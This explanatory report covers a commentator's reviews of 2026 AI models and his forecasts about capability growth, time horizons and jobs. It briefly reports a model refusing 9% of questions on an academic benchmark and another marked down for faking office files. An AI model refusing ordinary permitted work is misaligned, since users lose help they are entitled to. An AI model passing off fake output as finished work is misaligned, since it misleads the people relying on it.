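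Refusals also complicated the benchmark results. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some testers let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, while others counted each refusal as a failure. With Opus filling in, Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis index with 64.9, about 3.5 points above Opus 4.8 alone. It also set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, despite refusing 9% of the questions. Its standing dropped significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately, so the pair's high scores are a poor guide to using Fable 5 without a fallback.

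Every qualified its praise within the week. Its *The Moral of Fable* (2026) argued that the model was easy to justify for engineers, but that many other knowledge workers might find it only incrementally better. The *Wiki Index*, a third-party catalogue of Jones's videos, lists a later one in which Fable 5 directed 20 cheaper agents to rebuild a website for $8, about a tenth of the usual cost. Jones evidently thought Fable 5 was worth paying for to direct other agents, but too expensive for routine work.

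### GPT-5.6 and the case for two subscriptions

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, named Sol, Terra and Luna. In *Your Next AI Subscription Shouldn’t Be ChatGPT 5.6 Or Fable 5*, Jones declined to pick a winner between the OpenAI and Anthropic model families. He found OpenAI's models strong on long, clearly specified jobs, especially coding, but poor at inferring what was left unstated. Anthropic's handled ambiguity better and designed more tasteful interfaces. He advised people to look at their own best work and choose the family that speeds up that kind of thinking, or to pay for both.

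Jones had been ranking models to the nearest point, but he now said that benchmarks, including his own Dingo test, fail to capture how useful a leading model is in practice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, came to nearly the same view after collecting many users' reactions. He found Sol and Fable "very different" and saw room for both. On the podcast How I AI, by contrast, Sol beat Fable 5 "by a meaningful margin" across five categories, including product documents, prototypes and debugging. But the presenter's own taste made up 70% of that score, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, made up the other 30%. The result mostly shows that one experienced user preferred Sol, as one would expect from Jones's advice.

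### September 2026: Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Jones reviewed Fable 5.1 on 4 September, three days after its release. *Everyone’s Testing Claude Fable 5.1 On Code* (2026) describes two main tests. Jones gave the model the address of a house in Seattle, and it wrote code that produced a 37-second film tour in the 3D program Blender, which he does not know how to use. He then set the model to low effort and asked for the financial case for acquiring the camera maker GoPro. It returned a seven-sheet valuation, at $1.15 a share, and a 13-slide presentation.

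The quality at that setting impressed him, but he noted that low-effort work could leave out the sheets listing sources and checking formulas. That is a serious omission in a valuation, because without those sheets a reader can't tell whether a figure of $1.15 is sound. In a third test, a 100-word account of Toyota's entry into the US market, he found the prose plainer than Fable 5's, with fewer ornate metaphors.

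The research firm Signal65 tested Fable 5.1 a day after release and also found it strong. It made half as many weighted errors as GPT-5.6 Sol and 42% fewer than Anthropic's Opus 5. It completed 276 of 280 agent jobs, including all 160 that used well-governed data. The four failures all involved data that the testers had left as they found it, with the kind of mess that Jones's migration test imitates. However, Signal65 used thinking mode, so its figures don't measure how reliable the cheap setting is.

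Reviewers disagreed much more about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced it on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Fable 5.1 (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Three days later, Jones (2026) declared in *GPT-6 Astra Doesn’t Need Your Instructions Anymore* that artificial general intelligence had arrived in a practical sense. His main example was a test by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI. Mollick gave Astra tens of thousands of emails, along with calendars and years of writing, and left it alone for five days without instructions on how to proceed. It built a personal knowledge system that Mollick now uses daily. Jones later tested Astra himself on about 20 hours of paperwork and searching for a household's move to another state, according to the wiki page *GPT-6 Astra*.

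The newsletter Creator Economy reported nearly the opposite after less than a week. Astra often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, and it followed saved instructions unreliably. OpenAI's prompting guide acknowledges that the model can stop when a user expects it to continue. The newsletter's remedy was a standing instruction telling Astra to finish what it is asked to do, which fits poorly with Jones's title. Both accounts may be accurate. A model that works well for five days with a whole archive and a broad goal can still stop early on a short request in a chat window, the kind most people make.

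Other testers' opinions fell in between. Readers who commented on Latent Space's very large trial singled out Astra's ability to manage other agents and keep a long project coherent, at about six dollars an hour. One reader added that a fair price would include the time people spent checking the work. Parrott, a staff writer at Every, reported that her colleagues would try Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes but would keep using Fable 5.1 for a complicated product.

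All of these Astra reviews date from its first weeks. Mollick's daily use comes closest to confirming them over time, but it involves only one system that one person built. The catalogue of Jones's videos runs to early September and lists no review of Opus 5, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2.

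## Where Jones says capabilities are heading

Several forecasts about AI recur in Jones's reviews, and most of them began in videos that were not about any one model. The oldest dates from about April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and someone told Jones they couldn't see any improvement because the models they already used did their tasks well enough.

### Saturation in easy work

In the video that followed, transcribed in Learning Library's *Intelligence Saturation and Job Replacement*, Jones called this "intelligence saturation", the point at which a model does a task so well that a smarter one adds nothing. He compared it to the iPhone, which people still replace although new versions are no longer revolutionary. He did not feel saturated himself, but thought he might within a model or two.

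In 2026, Jones was still finding large differences between models. He expected them to show up in long, difficult work, and he thought models had little room left to improve at casual chat.

In March 2026, Jones found that Claude and Gemini answered the car wash question correctly and GPT-5.4 did not, so people could still notice a difference between the leading models even when asking something simple.

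Jones says that models are interchangeable on easy work and that the best model still matters. These claims are consistent because errors compound over a long job. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%, few people would notice the difference on a single request. Over 50 steps, however, the first has about a 60% chance of making no errors, and the second about 95%. The true gap may be smaller because real agents can catch some of their own errors.

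By the same arithmetic, the claim that the models are interchangeable for easy work doesn't hold for every company. One that uses AI to answer 10,000 simple questions a day would send out 100 wrong answers with the first model and 10 with the second.

### From doubts about scaling to "super-exponential" progress

Jones has changed his mind more about long jobs. In the saturation video, he argued that a job differs from a task because it requires pursuing a purpose over months or years. His optimistic guess was that agents would be able to do that for a week or two by about 2027.

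Jones explained his doubts more fully around June 2025, when he published a post called *Scaling Isn't Destiny*. In a video from about the same time, transcribed in Learning Library's *When Smarter Bots Aren't Enough*, he credited recent progress to larger sets of training data and to models that reason before they answer. He doubted that further improvements in both could produce a full AI colleague. Such a colleague would have to learn from experience after its release, follow several changes in a business at once, and pursue a goal for months. It would also need knowledge that people never share because saying it aloud has social consequences. Jones thought the necessary breakthroughs might take decades or never come.

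In late November, Jones was undecided about how much further scaling would take AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, had said in an interview that the age of scaling was ending. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they can do. Google, which had just released Gemini 3, saw no such limit. In Learning Library's *AI Models*, Jones says he is "not smart enough to decide who's right". He agreed with Sutskever that models look smarter on paper than in practice, but thought the best ones coped better with unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers share Sutskever's doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes bets on alternatives such as world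 models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves.

A month later Jones sounded much surer. In a video from the end of December, transcribed in Learning Library's *AI's Super‑Exponential Growth Timeline*, he said AI agents were on a "super-exponential" path and called 2025 "the last normal year". His main evidence was a new measurement from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times how long people take to do tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Jones gave this "time horizon" as 4 hours 45 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the description of AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes. Jones expected the horizon to reach 10 hours by the end of March 2026, 20 hours by the third quarter and perhaps 40 by December.

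Jones's forecast had changed less than his tone. Forty hours is one working week, and he had already guessed a week or two by about 2027. He now also believed that progress had become self-reinforcing, because AI was helping to train AI. He did not return to his objections from June. METR's measurements focus on software engineering, where a program usually either works or doesn't, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model can learn how a business works or balance conflicting goals.

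By September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jones had gone further and declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived in a practical sense. His main example, Ethan Mollick's five-day experiment, partly addresses the 2025 objections, since Astra worked from a broad goal and a huge archive. But five days is far short of the months of sustained purpose Jones had once said a colleague would need.

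### How fast the time horizon is growing

Jones's own numbers fit ordinary exponential growth. They go from 5 hours to 10, 20 and 40 in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time would get shorter.

There is some evidence that growth in AI time horizons has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from about 7.6 months to 3.6. According to the post's forecast, growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

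Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted different curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked which curves best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, a less dramatic explanation than Jones's, because a new technique can give progress a one-time boost, while AI that improves AI might keep accelerating it.

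The size of the acceleration also depends on the unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that METR's time horizon rises roughly exponentially with a model's total score on the test tasks, so steady gains in score become accelerating gains in hours. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. That comparison implies that Opus 4.6, released in February, at least doubled its predecessor's horizon, so the first step of Jones's forecast happened on schedule. The 20-hour and 40-hour steps need checking against METR's measurements from later in the year.

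Jones preferred this measure, which is expressed in hours, to ordinary benchmarks because it "does not top out" at 100%. Any set of test tasks still has a limit, though, and METR had to add longer tasks in its 2026 update.

The success rate matters more to someone who wants to delegate. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to about 27 minutes. If that figure also doubled three times in 2026, it would still be under four hours, much less than the week's work Jones was telling viewers to get ready to hand over.

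### Similar models, different tools

In his March 2026 review of GPT-5.4, Jones wrote that the models "are converging on capability and diverging on philosophy", and advised readers to look at what a benchmark measures before asking who won it. In his own tests, different models had won at different kinds of work. He also thought OpenAI's choice of benchmarks showed that the company was building infrastructure for agents more than a chatbot.

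Later results only partly support the convergence claim, because the leading models are often close together until one company releases something much better. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level in most outside tests that spring. But days after Jones reviewed Opus 4.8, Fable 5 beat it by 28 points on Every's programming benchmark.

Jones made the case for harnesses in the same week as the GPT-5.4 review, in a post comparing the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Personal Learnings summarises his argument that people compare the models when they should compare the working arrangements. Claude Code works in the user's own environment and builds a memory of the project, while Codex works in an isolated environment and returns the result. Jones cited a 36-point difference for one model in two harnesses. That is larger than most gaps between leading models, although a single example may be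 extreme.

If models have different strengths and harnesses add to the differences, it makes sense to route each kind of work to the tool that does it best. Routing is most useful when a whole project can go to one tool. In his post on coding tools, Jones warned that a team becomes more tied to a tool as the tool accumulates knowledge of the team's work. A team that splits a project between two tools benefits less from that knowledge in each. It also has to move material between them, and Jones complained in April 2025 about copying and pasting and about "arguing with a different AI".

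### Clean tasks and messy ones

Jones expects the remaining differences between models to appear in messy work. In the 2025 videos, he considered a task clean if anyone could easily tell whether it had succeeded. He thought AI was improving faster at code than at documents because code either runs or doesn't. His example of messy work was marketing, where a campaign has several goals, progress on one can hurt another, and the value of a new customer may not be clear for months or years.

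In the 2026 reviews, the source materials are more often messy, as with the car wash records in the data migration test. This is a different kind of difficulty because the job has right answers, down to the number of customers. Models improved at it quickly. In March, GPT-5.4 accepted "Mickey Mouse" as a customer in the database. By June, Opus 4.8 was excluding that entry and tracing each payment to its source.

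That progress supports the forecast that gains would appear in long, difficult work. It is much weaker evidence about marketing, which has no answer key. Even the Dingo business plan is graded on its documents, without any test of whether the litter box sells.

### Imagination and jobs

Jones argues that as models take on longer work, their use becomes limited by what people think to give them. In December 2025 he asked viewers whether they had anything for an AI to do that would take them a week. The wiki page *Entity*, someone else's notes on Jones, calls the skill of thinking up such work "technical imagination" and says people develop it by using the models. Companies can't get it by hiring a few visionaries. Jones wants them to give capable models to employees who already know the business, and to let those employees run expensive queries without asking permission. He also cites the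 history of factory electrification to argue that companies will gain little from adding AI without changing how they work.

Mollick's experiment fits this claim, since few people would think of giving a model years of email and leaving it alone for five days. But Jones's own tests show that checking the work is another limit. He had no trouble thinking of a use for GPT-5.5 when he gave it 465 business files, but someone had to inspect the resulting database before he could judge it unsafe for production. When checking takes most of the time, thinking of more tasks only adds to the work waiting to be checked.

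Because Jones distinguishes tasks from jobs, he thinks only jobs that consist purely of execution are at risk. Other jobs, in his view, also involve purpose, unspoken knowledge and judgment about what is worth doing. In the December video he said that agents would not let him, as a non-lawyer, match the work of a lawyer with decades of experience, and that such expertise would become more valuable.

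This is a good argument that AI won't take over everything an experienced lawyer does, but it doesn't show that law firms will need as many lawyers. In the same video, Jones said that people who can give a week's work to each of two or three agents will be "running circles around" everyone else. If he's right, a firm could employ fewer lawyers and still have all the judgment it needs, even though none of the lawyers' jobs was pure execution.

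### Grading the 2025 predictions

Jones made 17 predictions in January 2025 and graded them himself that August, in a video transcribed in Learning Library's *2025 AI Prediction Scorecard*. He counted seven hits, six partial hits and four misses. Several were about social life, including AI weddings (a miss). These are the ones that depended most on what AI could do:

| Prediction for 2025 | Jones's grade | How precise it was |
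|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content fills social feeds | Hit | Broad trend; he cited nearly 40% of Instagram feeds |
| Voice becomes important | Hit | Broad trend |
| AI becomes a colleague outside tech | Mostly a hit | Broad trend; he cited 45% of US workers using AI tools |
| Memory "changes everything" | Hit | Broad trend; he relied partly on companies' investment in it |
| Deepfakes cause an authentication crisis | Hit | Specified a fraud using a chief executive's cloned voice, which he had not seen happen |
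| Big tech's agents end in a fiasco | Partial | Specified billions in lost market value, which he could not show |
| The AGI debate "gets weird" | Partial | No agreed meaning for either "AGI" or "weird" |
| Humanoid robots have an "iPhone moment" | Miss | Loose, apart from a robot advert at the 2026 Super Bowl |
| Smart mirrors attract heavy investment | Miss | Loose |

Jones's most generous grade is for his deepfake forecast. He counted it as a hit because the trend supported it, though he admitted that the specific fraud had not happened as far as he knew. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which every forecast specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and every verdict is published with a reason. Those forecasters also grade themselves, and they scored their ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. Jones has a higher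 share of full hits, 41% against 20%, probably in part because his forecasts are worded more loosely.

He was franker about what he had left out, saying he should have foreseen that 2025 would be the year of AI coding, and that excellent open models, many of them Chinese, would spread while Meta's Llama declined. These omissions matter more than the mirrors, since he thought AI was improving fastest at coding. He also said that AGI would matter less than he had thought in January, but thirteen months later he announced that it had arrived.

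### The bets for 2026

In late December 2025, Jones published a post with nine bets for the coming year. He also talks through his bets, without numbering them, in a holiday video transcribed in Learning Library's *AI 2026*. Most are about how people build with AI. He expected standard protocols to matter more than clever prompts, teams to put tighter constraints on models, and more companies to succeed with software built on other firms' models, as the code editor Cursor had. He also expected employers to favour people who understand both AI and their own field.

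Jones thought Google's image model Nano Banana Pro would make generated graphics normal at work, with whole slide decks made of images. In his own 2026 tests, he still asked for conventional office files and marked Gemini 3.1 Pro down for faking them. He also predicted "a huge year" for robotics, starting in controlled settings such as warehouses, with a big push into homes. He wouldn't predict a robot that does the laundry, and he gave no number of robots or sales by which to judge his robotics prediction.

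His most testable idea was that language models would do best in narrow roles inside a larger workflow, with ordinary code doing the counting, checking and retrying. This is sensible for a task like payroll, where the steps are known and the totals must be exact. But in the "super-exponential" video from around the same time, he urged viewers to prepare to delegate a week's work to an agent, which doesn't fit easily with keeping models in narrow roles. In 2026 he tended to choose examples of delegation, such as Fable 5 directing 20 cheaper agents to rebuild a website and Astra working out how to organise Mollick's archive without being told.
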